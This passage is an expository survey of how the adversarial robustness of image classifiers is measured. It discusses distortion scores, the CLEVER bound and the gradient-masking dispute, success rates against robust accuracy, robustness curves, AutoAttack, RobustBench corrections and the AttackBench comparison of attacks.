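- The squared norm divided by the pixels gives about 4.0 millionths.

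Su and colleagues fitted a curve through the networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness, and at Inception-v3's accuracy its value is about 4.3 millionths. Inception-v3 was not one of those networks, so it should lie at or below the curve. So 6.7 is unlikely, but both of the other values are possible, and only the squared version is free of the bias. The available evidence therefore can't show whether the 2018 study's l2 results are biased against networks with large inputs. The l-infinity results don't have this problem.

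### CLEVER: estimating a lower limit

Weng and colleagues designed CLEVER, the estimate of a lower limit that Su and colleagues also computed. Let $g(x)$ be the correct class's lead over the target class in logits, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which this lead can change anywhere within a distance $R$ of the picture. No change smaller than both $R$ and $g(x)/L$ can then bring the lead down to zero. The rate $L$ is called a local *Lipschitz constant*, and it equals the largest gradient norm in the region:

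$$L = \max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla g(x')\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

For l2 distortion, $q$ is 2 and the norm is the ordinary length of the gradient. For l-infinity, $q$ is 1 and the norm is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, because an attacker can change every input value at once and the effects add up.

With the exact $L$, this limit is a theorem. But $L$ is a maximum over a region with more than 100,000 dimensions, which nobody can search exhaustively. Weng and colleagues estimate it as follows:

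1. Pick 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the picture, compute the gradient norm at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end-point as $L$.
4. Divide the lead by this end-point, and cap the result at 5.

The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the maxima of large random samples approach a stable distribution, it belongs to one of three families, of which only the reverse Weibull has a finite upper end. Suppose the 500 maxima lie between 14 and 18 and the fitted curve ends at 20. With a lead of 6, the score is 6/20 = 0.3, as in the earlier example. Using the largest sampled gradient directly would give 6/18 = 0.33, which is less cautious.

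Weng and colleagues tested the fit, and for nearly all pictures they could not reject it. But a good fit doesn't show that the samples came near the steepest points. In so many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so nearly every random point is about 5 away from the picture. On Inception-v3, this is random noise of about 0.01 per colour value. The C&W examples lie only about 0.6 away, in carefully chosen directions. If the lead falls more steeply along those directions than at any sampled point, CLEVER overestimates the safe distance.

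CLEVER's l2 score with random targets was higher than the distortion C&W had already achieved for 23% of the pictures on Inception-v3 and 2% on each of the other two networks. Each of these pictures therefore has an adversarial example inside the region that is supposed to be safe according to the score. Weng and colleagues say that most of the excesses on Inception-v3 are fairly small.

CLEVER also ranks the three networks in the reverse of the C&W order. Its mean scores for random targets are 0.466 for Inception-v3, 0.439 for MobileNet and 0.299 for ResNet-50. Even if these scores were true lower limits, they would put ResNet-50 between 0.299 and 0.647 and Inception-v3 between 0.466 and 0.595. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which network is more robust.

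### The dispute over gradient masking

Soon after CLEVER appeared, Goodfellow (2018) showed in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that its scores can be too high for networks with *gradient masking*. The gradients of these networks are useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples exist nearby. CLEVER uses gradients to estimate how quickly the predicted class's lead can shrink, so small masked gradients raise the score.

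An extreme case is a network that first rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. Its output changes only when a value crosses a rounding threshold, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. CLEVER would then give the network the highest possible score, even if a tiny change that moved a few pixel values across thresholds changed the label.

Goodfellow objected more broadly that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A security guarantee needs a distance within which no adversarial example can exist, and sampling can't establish one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) repeats the point, calling it a soundness problem.

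Weng and colleagues' own results seem to include an example of masking. They tested a defence called bounded ReLU, which caps the output of each unit in the network, so no gradient passes through a unit that has reached its cap. On MNIST, with the least likely label as the target, the defence barely changed the mean C&W distortion (from 2.377 to 2.349) but raised the mean CLEVER score from 1.257 to 3.312. This put the estimated lower limit (CLEVER) well above the upper limit (C&W), which is impossible for true limits. But masking can't explain every such case. On a CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer and no defence, the mean CLEVER score for the runner-up label was 0.599, more than twice the C&W distortion of 0.262.

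The CLEVER team replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER uses logits, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that occur when a network's final probabilities get very close to 0 or 1. CLEVER also samples gradients at many randomly altered pictures, some of which are likely to fall outside a small masked region around the original. For layers with no usable gradient, such as rounding, the team proposed using a smooth approximation to compute gradients.

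These answers deal with only some kinds of masking. Using logits doesn't help when units deep inside the network have reached a cap, as with bounded ReLU, and the smooth approximation requires the experimenter to know which layer causes the masking. Even with these fixes, CLEVER's estimate is not a guarantee. The method is still in use, and the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) presents it as a way to estimate local Lipschitz constants. In a comparison of networks, CLEVER is best treated as a second estimate of robustness, with different errors from an attack's.

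### What a distortion score leaves out

Even an exact minimum distortion would be a poor guide to what a person sees. In a 224 by 224 colour image, changing every value by 0.0026, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, gives an l2 distortion of 1. Changing 25 values by 0.2 gives the same distortion, but as a small speck that someone might notice.

Some of the measured distortions are also too small for an image file to store. The C&W average of 0.595 on Inception-v3 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.3 steps per value. Saving the picture would round many of these changes away, which might well restore the correct label. Su and colleagues' code measures distortion before rounding, whereas Maho and colleagues measure it afterwards.

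Averages also hide how vulnerability varies between pictures. Suppose fooling network A takes a distortion of 0.02 on every picture, while fooling network B takes 0.002 on 40% of the pictures and 0.032 on the other 60%. The means are equal, and the median makes B look more robust, at 0.032 against 0.02. Yet an attacker with a distortion budget of 0.005 can fool B on 40% of the pictures and A on none. With a budget of 0.025, the attacker can fool A on every picture but B on only 40%. A robustness curve, which plots accuracy against the budget, shows both differences.

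## Success rate: how often an attack works within a budget

A distortion score measures how much an attack has to change a picture to fool the network. A success rate measures the share of pictures on which the attack can fool the network without exceeding a distortion budget set in advance.

For untargeted attacks, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, count only the pictures that the network classifies correctly before the attack. If $x'$ is the picture the attack returns for $x$, then

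$$\text{success rate} = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } C(x)=y \text{ and } C(x')\neq y}{\text{number of pictures with } C(x)=y}.$$

Robust accuracy, by contrast, has all test pictures in its denominator.

For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide the number of pictures that end up with the target label by the total number of test pictures. The successes therefore include a few pictures that the network gave the target label before the attack. On CIFAR-10 they draw the target at random from the nine wrong labels, so a picture that the network already misclassifies has a one in nine chance of having the target label. Of 200 such pictures, about 22 would count as successes without any change. Su and colleagues avoid this by leaving out misclassified pictures for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

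### How the denominator changes the figure

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and an untargeted attack fools it on 600 of those 800.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on correctly classified pictures | 600 / 800 | 75% |
| Success rate on all pictures, with prior errors counted as successes | (200 + 600) / 1,000 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |

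Cinà and colleagues use the second definition, which makes the success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100%. With the first definition, the relation is

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate}),$$

which here gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

Because robust accuracy depends on clean accuracy in this way, *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of black-box attacks on defended models, uses success rate instead.

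Robust accuracy and the attack's success rate on correctly classified pictures can rank models differently. Dong and colleagues tested two defended CIFAR-10 models with DeepFool, an attack that steps towards the nearest point where the label changes, at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The first model, RSE, adds random noise inside the network and averages several predictions. The second, Convex, is trained to minimise a provable upper limit on the loss within a budget. RSE had the higher robust accuracy, at 35.9% compared with 32.9% for Convex. But their clean accuracies were 86.1% and 66.3%, so the attack fooled RSE on about 58% of the pictures it had classified correctly and Convex on about 50%.

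Robust accuracy is more useful than success rate for someone who needs correct labels under attack, since a wrong label does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it. Success rate measures vulnerability more directly, but it still doesn't compare the two models fairly, because it is calculated on different images for each.

### One curve, two readings

Success rate and minimum distortion both come from the same list of numbers. Let $d_i$ be the minimum distortion for picture $i$, with $d_i = 0$ if the network misclassifies the picture before the attack. The robustness curve is the share of the $N$ test pictures that need more than the budget:

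$$R(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of pictures with } d_i > \epsilon}{N}.$$

If five pictures have minimum distortions of 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08, two of them survive an attack with a budget of 0.03, so robust accuracy is 40%. We can also fix the share of pictures fooled and find the budget the attacker needs. Fooling at least half of them takes a budget of 0.02, which is the median distortion. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget is 0.03, which is also the mean distortion.

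The choice of which pictures to count also affects the measured distortion. If the experimenter leaves out the picture that the network misclassified from the start, the median distortion rises from 0.02 to 0.03 and the mean from 0.03 to 0.0375.

Dong and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with I-FGSM and report a median distortion of 0.030 and a robust accuracy of 48.3% at 8/255 (about 0.031). These figures describe nearly the same point on the curve, since half the pictures withstand the attack at 0.030 and slightly fewer do at 0.031. Papers that introduce new attacks often report only one of the two, which makes their results hard to compare, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out.

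C&W and I-FGSM with a binary search over budgets both give the whole curve of accuracy against budget at once. Since either attack may miss the closest adversarial example, the measured curve can lie above the true one but never below it. Certified methods prove that no adversarial example exists within a budget, and they give a curve that lies below the true one, often far below, as Croce and colleagues note.

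*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends extending the plot of accuracy against distortion budget until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit on distortion, an attacker can replace the picture with one of another class. An attack that still fails on some pictures at a huge budget is therefore faulty.

### Curves that cross

A single budget is enough to rank two networks only if their curves don't cross. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) gives an example with two small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. One was trained adversarially, and the other was trained on a provable limit, like Convex. The table shows their robust accuracy, converted from their error rates.

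| l-infinity budget | Adversarial training | Training on a provable limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% |
| 8/255 | 8% | 27% |

Straight lines drawn between these points cross near 2/255. Below that, the adversarially trained network is more robust. At 8/255, the other network classifies more than three times as many pictures correctly. The median distortions on the same lines are about 2.2/255 and 2.5/255, which barely reflect the large gap at 8/255.

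All three budgets are within the range that CIFAR-10 papers commonly use. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already proposed reporting the full curve instead.

Some crossings occur because the networks were trained with different budgets. Liu and colleagues compared two adversarially trained ResNet-152 networks, one trained with a budget of 4/255 and the other with 16/255. At a test budget of 4/255, the first had a robust accuracy of 46.7% and the second 41.0%. At 8/255, the second was more accurate. A benchmark with a single budget therefore favours networks trained for that budget.

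Which of two networks is more robust can also depend on the test budget when both were trained with the same budget. Dong and colleagues compared the network of Mądry and colleagues with one trained by TRADES, a variant of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy. Both were trained with a budget of 8/255. The TRADES network was more robust at a test budget of 0.05 but less robust at 0.15. The result at 0.15 may matter less in practice, because that budget allows every colour value to change by up to 38 of its 255 steps.

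Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured how common such changes are among 30 defended models. They ranked the models at ten budgets using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Under the l2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in rank across these budgets. Under l-infinity, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two places.

These figures probably make the problem look worse than it is for someone using a standard budget. Every robustness curve starts at the network's clean accuracy, so a ranking at a tiny budget mostly reflects clean accuracy, and some reordering is expected as the budget grows. Scionis and colleagues report only one pair of l-infinity curves that crossed beyond the standard budget.

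One proposal is to rank models by the area under the curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that is as robust on each picture as the best real model. This ranking doesn't require choosing a budget, but it doesn't show at which budgets each model is strong, and two curves that cross can have the same area.

### The dispute over transformers

Tang and colleagues, in *RobustART*, found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks, but Mahmood and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021), found no such advantage. Liu and colleagues attribute the conflict to the different budgets used in the two studies.

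The explanation is plausible. Mahmood and colleagues used an l-infinity budget of 0.062 on ImageNet, about four times the 4/255 that is now common. A white-box attack that strong leaves networks with standard training little accuracy, so a real difference at smaller budgets could disappear at this one. But the budget may be only part of the reason, because the studies also differ in their networks and training. Tang and colleagues aligned the training recipes as far as they could, whereas Mahmood and colleagues compared vision transformers with ResNets and with Big Transfer models, which are large convolutional networks pre-trained on extra data.

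The curves that Liu and colleagues measured for networks with standard training also suggest that transformers differ too much to be treated as one category. The original vision transformer was the most robust at large budgets, while the accuracy of some newer transformers, such as Swin, fell quickly as the budget grew.

### Why success rates could not rank the 18 networks

In the 2018 study, most success rates were too low or too high to distinguish the networks. Targeted FGSM succeeded on fewer than 3% of images for every network and setting. A single step rarely produces one particular label out of 1,000, so the low rate reflects the weakness of the attack rather than the robustness of the networks. The iterative attacks reached the same kind of target almost every time.

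I-FGSM had a high targeted success rate on all 18 networks after only ten rounds. C&W and EAD-L1 reached almost 100% on nearly all of them when the confidence margin $\kappa$ was 0. These two attacks have no distortion budget, so a high success rate shows mainly that the search worked. AlexNet and NASNet can both score 100% even if fooling one takes several times as much distortion as fooling the other.

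Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend reporting distortion for attacks without a budget. Alternatively, the experimenter can choose a distortion threshold and count any adversarial example that exceeds it as a failed attack. This converts the distortions into a success rate at a fixed budget, which can distinguish the networks by robustness if the threshold is neither too small nor too large.

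### Confidence margins and the scale of the logits

Raising $\kappa$ spread out the success rates, but the differences had little to do with robustness. At $\kappa = 40$, the rate for MobileNet-0.50-160 was near zero, even though that network is easily fooled.

A margin of 40 is extremely strict. The softmax turns a difference in logits into a ratio of probabilities, so the target label must be at least $e^{40}$ (more than $10^{17}$) times as probable as any other. An image that the network labels as the target with a margin of 39 still counts as a failure.

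Su and colleagues attribute the result to the range of the logits, which differs between networks. Suppose two networks both switch to the target label at a distortion of 0.002. As the attack continues, the target logit's lead over the others grows to 60 on the first but levels off at 25 on the second. The attack succeeds on both networks at $\kappa = 0$ but only on the first at $\kappa = 40$, although the label was equally easy to change on both.

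If networks differed only in the scale of their logits, an experimenter could correct for this by setting $\kappa$ in proportion to each network's typical lead on ordinary pictures. This correction wouldn't help if the leads level off for other reasons, and Su and colleagues conclude that success rates at a large $\kappa$ can't be used to measure robustness. The margin is still useful because it makes adversarial examples more likely to fool other networks.

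### A study in which a larger budget hardly mattered

On a robustness curve, a larger budget never lowers the success rate. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, nevertheless found almost no relation between success rate and distortion. They tested four convolutional networks and three transformers on four sets of medical images, with seven attacks and five l-infinity budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. They tested the examples made on each network against every network of the same type, for a total of 3,500 configurations.

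Across all configurations, the correlation between success rate and l2 distortion was only 0.03. For the convolutional networks, the black-box success rate rose from 75.5% to 79.0% as the budget grew 16-fold, while the white-box rate stayed between 93.1% and 94.1%. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate and distortion measure different aspects of an attack, and that success rate alone is not an adequate measure of robustness.

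The white-box result is expected, since undefended networks often fail at the smallest of these budgets. The black-box result is more surprising, because examples made on another network with a change of at most 2/255 are usually much less effective, and a larger budget should make them considerably more effective.

A likely explanation is that the networks misclassified most of the images before any attack. Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet, whose classes include dog breeds and fire trucks, and did not fine-tune them on the medical images. The networks therefore had not been trained to identify the tissue in a microscope slide. Random guessing would mislabel 80% of the images in the five-class set, 86% in the seven-class set and 89% in the nine-class set. The fourth set allows several labels per image, so its error rate is harder to predict.

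Curl and colleagues also define success rate as the percentage of inputs that the network misclassifies after the change, including those it misclassified before. If the convolutional networks had misclassified 70% of the images from the start, the success rate could only range from 70% to 100%. A rise from 75.5% to 79.0% would then mean that the attack went from fooling the networks on 18% of the images they had classified correctly to 30%, so the prior errors would have hidden most of the budget's effect.

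This explanation is an inference. Curl and colleagues don't report accuracy on the unmodified images, so their results can't confirm it. Two other patterns in the data do fit it:

- The success rate depended much more on the target model than on the source model. Against ResNet-50 it was between 72.0% and 73.5%, whichever other convolutional network had supplied the examples. Against Inception-v3 it was between 81.2% and 82.4%.
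- Six of the seven attacks had nearly the same average black-box success rate, between 80.5% and 81.4%, although they ranged from single-step FGSM to much more elaborate methods. The seventh reached 92.3%, but it combined gradients from all the networks in a group, apparently including the target.

If most of the errors counted as successes were ones the target model already made, the source model and the attack would make little difference.

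The correlation is also weaker evidence about the networks than it seems. The l2 distortion in this study is the size of the change an attack made within a budget set by the experimenters, rather than the smallest change that would have fooled the network. When the success rate barely changes with the budget, a correlation near zero is almost inevitable. Fine-tuning the networks and counting only the images they classify correctly would show whether the effect is real.

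## Making the attack strong enough to trust the score

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or one exists and the attack missed it. A benchmark counts both cases as robustness, so a weak attack makes networks look more robust than they are, and it exaggerates the robustness of some networks far more than others.

Feature scattering, a variant of adversarial training, shows how large this effect can be. Its inventors reported a robust accuracy of 60.6% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, compared with 47.0% reported for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Croce and Hein (2020) ran a stronger set of attacks on both in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, and robust accuracy fell to 36.6% for feature scattering and 44.0% for the Mądry network.

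### Gradient masking

The main cause of such overestimates is gradient masking, the problem that Goodfellow raised against CLEVER. Unusually large logits are enough to cause it. Write $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big).$$

Every term in the sum contains the probability of a wrong label as a factor. If the correct label's logit is 5 higher than that of its only close rival, the rival's probability is about 0.007. Multiplying all the logits by 30 changes no label, but it raises the lead to 150 and cuts the rival's probability to about $10^{-65}$. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which round anything that small to zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient entry, so they still work when gradients are tiny, but a zero gradient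 has no sign, so they leave the image unchanged.

Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence based on neural level sets. Nearly all its gradient entries were zero, and PGD barely worked until they divided the logits by a constant. An attack using the cross-entropy loss reduced the network's accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%, while other attacks reduced it to 40.2%.

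A defence can also mask gradients by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, described three ways this happens and a remedy for each:

- The defence contains a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. The attacker runs the defence unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing gradients. They called this Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
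- The defence is random, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages gradients over many runs.
- The defence passes the picture through a very long computation, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on the way back. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables that avoid the long computation.

They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially.

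One of the seven was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.69 both become 1111110000, so a small change to a pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged and the gradient is zero. Combined with adversarial training, the defense had a reported robust accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce this to 30%, below the 47% they measured for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding. The thermometer-encoded network had been trained against a weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

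Their own results had suggested that their white-box attack was too weak. It had only reduced the accuracy to 80%, while adversarial examples made on another network had reduced it to 67%, and an attacker with more information should not do worse. Athalye and colleagues listed this among five signs of masking. The other four are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, that random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient-based attack finds none, that a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, and that an unlimited budget doesn't raise it to 100%.

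Researchers then began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, objected that a defence can show none of the five signs and still get its score from masked gradients.

### Attacks tailored to one defence

An *adaptive attack*, designed with full knowledge of the finished defence, is a more demanding test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) made adaptive attacks the central requirement for evaluating a defence. Researchers developed existing attacks and their default settings against older defences, so a new defence's success against them is weak evidence of robustness.

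By 2020 nearly every paper proposing a defence included an adaptive attack, but these attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and got around all of them using known techniques. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

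k-winners-take-all was one of the thirteen. In each layer, it keeps only the $k$ largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the picture changes which outputs survive, so the network's scores jump about and the gradient at one point says little about the next.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". This is a problem for a benchmark, which has to treat dozens of networks alike. If a different expert designs the attack for each network, differences in scores may reflect the experts' skill or patience. Running the same fixed attack on every network avoids this, but gradient masking will weaken the attack on some of them.

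### AutoAttack's four attacks

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in this order:

1. *APGD with the cross-entropy loss.* APGD is a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, which for a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best picture found so far.
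2. *APGD with a targeted loss.* The loss here is a ratio of logit differences, and the attack aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. *FAB*, also with nine targets. It looks for the smallest change that reaches the target label, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. *Square Attack*, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. It uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

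The untargeted form of the ratio in the second attack is the easiest to follow. Let $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ be the largest and third-largest logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

If the correct label's logit is 8 and the next two are 5 and 2, the loss is −(8 − 5)/(8 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by ten gives −30/60, the same value. Scaling up the logits therefore doesn't make this loss's gradient vanish, as it can with cross-entropy.

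AutoAttack counts a picture as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds. Further attacks on that picture can't change the score, so each attack runs only on the pictures that the network still classifies correctly. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the first attack cuts the number of correctly classified test pictures from 8,714 to 4,475 out of 10,000. The other three attacks run only on those 4,475, and together they succeed on 71 of them.

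The first attack would almost have been enough for that network. The table, with figures from Croce and Hein, shows how far it can fall short on others. The middle columns give the robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 when each attack runs alone, at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
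|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 | 60.6 |
| Neural level sets | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

FAB didn't fool the k-winners-take-all network on any picture, while Square Attack, usually the weakest of the four attacks on CIFAR-10, was the most successful. If a benchmark used only one of these attacks, its ranking of the four defences would depend on which one.

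AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of 49 deterministic models, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original attack needed much more computation. Targeted APGD was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks. It was at most 12 points behind the best attack on any model, whereas the cross-entropy version of APGD was 89 points behind on one.

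### RobustBench's rules

RobustBench, the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It fixes one budget for each dataset and norm, and its maintainers run the attack themselves instead of relying on the figures that researchers submit. They also exclude three kinds of model for which they consider a standard attack unreliable:

- *Models whose gradients are mostly zero*, for example because they round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on these, attacks without gradients tend to be weaker, and BPDA needs an approximation designed for each defence.
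- *Models with random components.* Averaging gradients over many runs often works but not always. The label can also change from one run to the next, so robust accuracy needs a different definition.
- *Models that run an optimisation loop while classifying*, for instance to clean up the picture first. Computing gradients through the loop is very difficult or expensive, and attackers usually need losses written by hand.

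Randomness can make a network genuinely more robust, but these rules keep even good randomised defences off the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and say they will lift the restrictions if reliable standard tests become available. The restrictions seem right for a ranking, because a badly overestimated entry at the top does more damage than a missing one.

Some models that satisfy the rules still mask their gradients. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning if Square Attack, run after the three white-box attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points (20 images on CIFAR-10). This automates the check for one of the five signs of masking. Croce and colleagues added the warning because of k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack had lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 points. The check can't detect masking that also defeats Square Attack.

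The leaderboard also lists each model's *best known robust accuracy*, the lowest accuracy measured under AutoAttack or any other valid attack. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard ranks models by this figure. This combines a standard test with the adaptive attacks that Tramèr and colleagues consider indispensable.

### Corrections on the leaderboard

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for l-infinity attacks had 99 rows, and in 16 of them the best known robust accuracy was lower than AutoAttack's figure. The difference was less than 0.4 percentage points in twelve of those rows, but between 2 and 11 in the other four.

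| Defence | AutoAttack (%) | Best known (%) | Attack behind the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50 | 7.40 | Square Attack with 30 restarts, plus APGD |
| Neural ODE | 71.28 | 64.20 | APGD examples made on the network it builds on |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08 | 68.94 | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28 | 73.10 | APGD with BPDA |

The neural-ODE defence adds a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. MeanSparse adds an operation to a finished network that suppresses small variations of its features around their mean. The larger MeanSparse model would rank first with its AutoAttack figure of 75.28%, but the correction put it second, behind a network with 73.71%.

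That network is the one MeanSparse had been added to. The other two add-on entries follow the same pattern. The neural-ODE model builds on a network with a best known accuracy of 66.56%. AutoAttack scored the model almost 5 points above that, but the corrected figure is more than 2 points below it. The smaller MeanSparse model went from 1 point above its base network to 2 points below. In all three cases, the apparent gain disappeared once someone chose an attack to suit the add-on. This doesn't prove that the add-ons do harm, because the figures for the base networks may also be too high.

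An entry may lack a correction only because nobody has tried hard to break it. The k-winners-take-all figure may still be too high, because the leaderboard cites an adaptive attack that cut the accuracy of another network with this defence, an adversarially trained ResNet-18, to 0.16%.

### AttackBench: comparing the attacks themselves

AutoAttack's four attacks were a reasonable selection in 2020, but choosing well requires a fair comparison of attacks. Papers that introduce a new attack often give it more computation than the attacks they compare it with, or use poor implementations of those attacks. AttackBench, by Cinà and colleagues, tests 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original code. Each implementation gets at most 2,000 queries per picture, and computing the network's output or a gradient counts as one query each. The benchmark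 keeps the best adversarial example found within that limit, even if the attack would have returned a worse one.

The score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack that uses the smallest distortion any of them found for each picture. Let $\rho$ be the network's clean accuracy, and $\epsilon_0$ the budget at which the best attack fools it on every picture. Let $A$ be the area under the robustness curve from 0 to $\epsilon_0$, which is smaller for a stronger attack. The *optimality* of an attack is

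$$\xi = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}} .$$

An attack that always matches the best has a score of 1, and one that never succeeds within $\epsilon_0$ has a score of 0. Suppose a network classifies four pictures correctly and two attacks find these distortions:

| Picture | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
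| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Here $\rho$ is 1 and $\epsilon_0$ is 0.04. The area under each curve is the mean distortion, with anything above 0.04 counted as 0.04. The areas are 0.025 for A, 0.0275 for B and 0.0225 for the best of both. Attack A scores (0.04 − 0.025)/(0.04 − 0.0225) = 0.86, and B scores 0.71. Neither reaches 1, because each misses a closer adversarial example that the other finds.

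Cinà and colleagues averaged this score over five CIFAR-10 models and, separately, four ImageNet models. In the l-infinity norm, the targeted APGD attack came first, with 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet, which supports its place in AutoAttack. In the l2 norm, DDN, an attack that adjusts the direction and size of the change separately, came first, although APGD tied with it on CIFAR-10 at 92.9%. σ-zero was best at changing as few values as possible, and PDPGD and APGD led in the l1 norm.

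I-FGSM, which Su and colleagues used for the l-infinity distortions in their 2018 study of 18 networks, did well in AttackBench, with 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on ImageNet. C&W, which they used for l2, was not among the top five. But Cinà and colleagues had to shorten its search to fit AttackBench's query limit, whereas Su and colleagues' example command allowed up to 9,000 steps per picture, or about 18,000 queries. C&W's low rank is therefore weak evidence against the 2018 l2 distortions.

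Two implementations of the same attack could differ more than two different attacks. On ImageNet, one library's version of APGD scored 97% in the l-infinity norm, while the original scored 39.1%. The library used the ratio loss by default, and the original used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, another library's APGD scored 26% in the l1 norm, compared with 90.9% for the original, because it started from five random points instead of one and used up its queries.

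Cinà and colleagues also report five programming errors in attack code, though they describe only three, all of which cause crashes. The original code of the BB attack crashes unless it starts from a misclassified version of every picture. The TorchAttacks version of DeepFool fails when a label equals the number of classes, and the Foolbox version of the FMN attack reads outside its data while projecting a picture. A poor default setting is more dangerous for a benchmark than a visible crash, because the program finishes normally and the network looks robust.

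Optimality can also mislead, because it measures how far an attack is from the best one in the collection, which may be far from the true minimum. If a network masks its gradients from all 102 implementations, some of them will still score close to 100%.

### SDM, a 2026 challenger

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SDM* that attacks like PGD optimize the wrong objective. Raising the cross-entropy loss lowers the probability of the correct label, but the model's prediction changes only if a wrong label becomes more probable than the correct one. In their example, one altered picture has a 30% probability for the correct label and at most 20% for any other, so the attack has failed. Another has 35% for the correct label and 57% for a wrong one, so the attack has succeeded, although the loss is lower.

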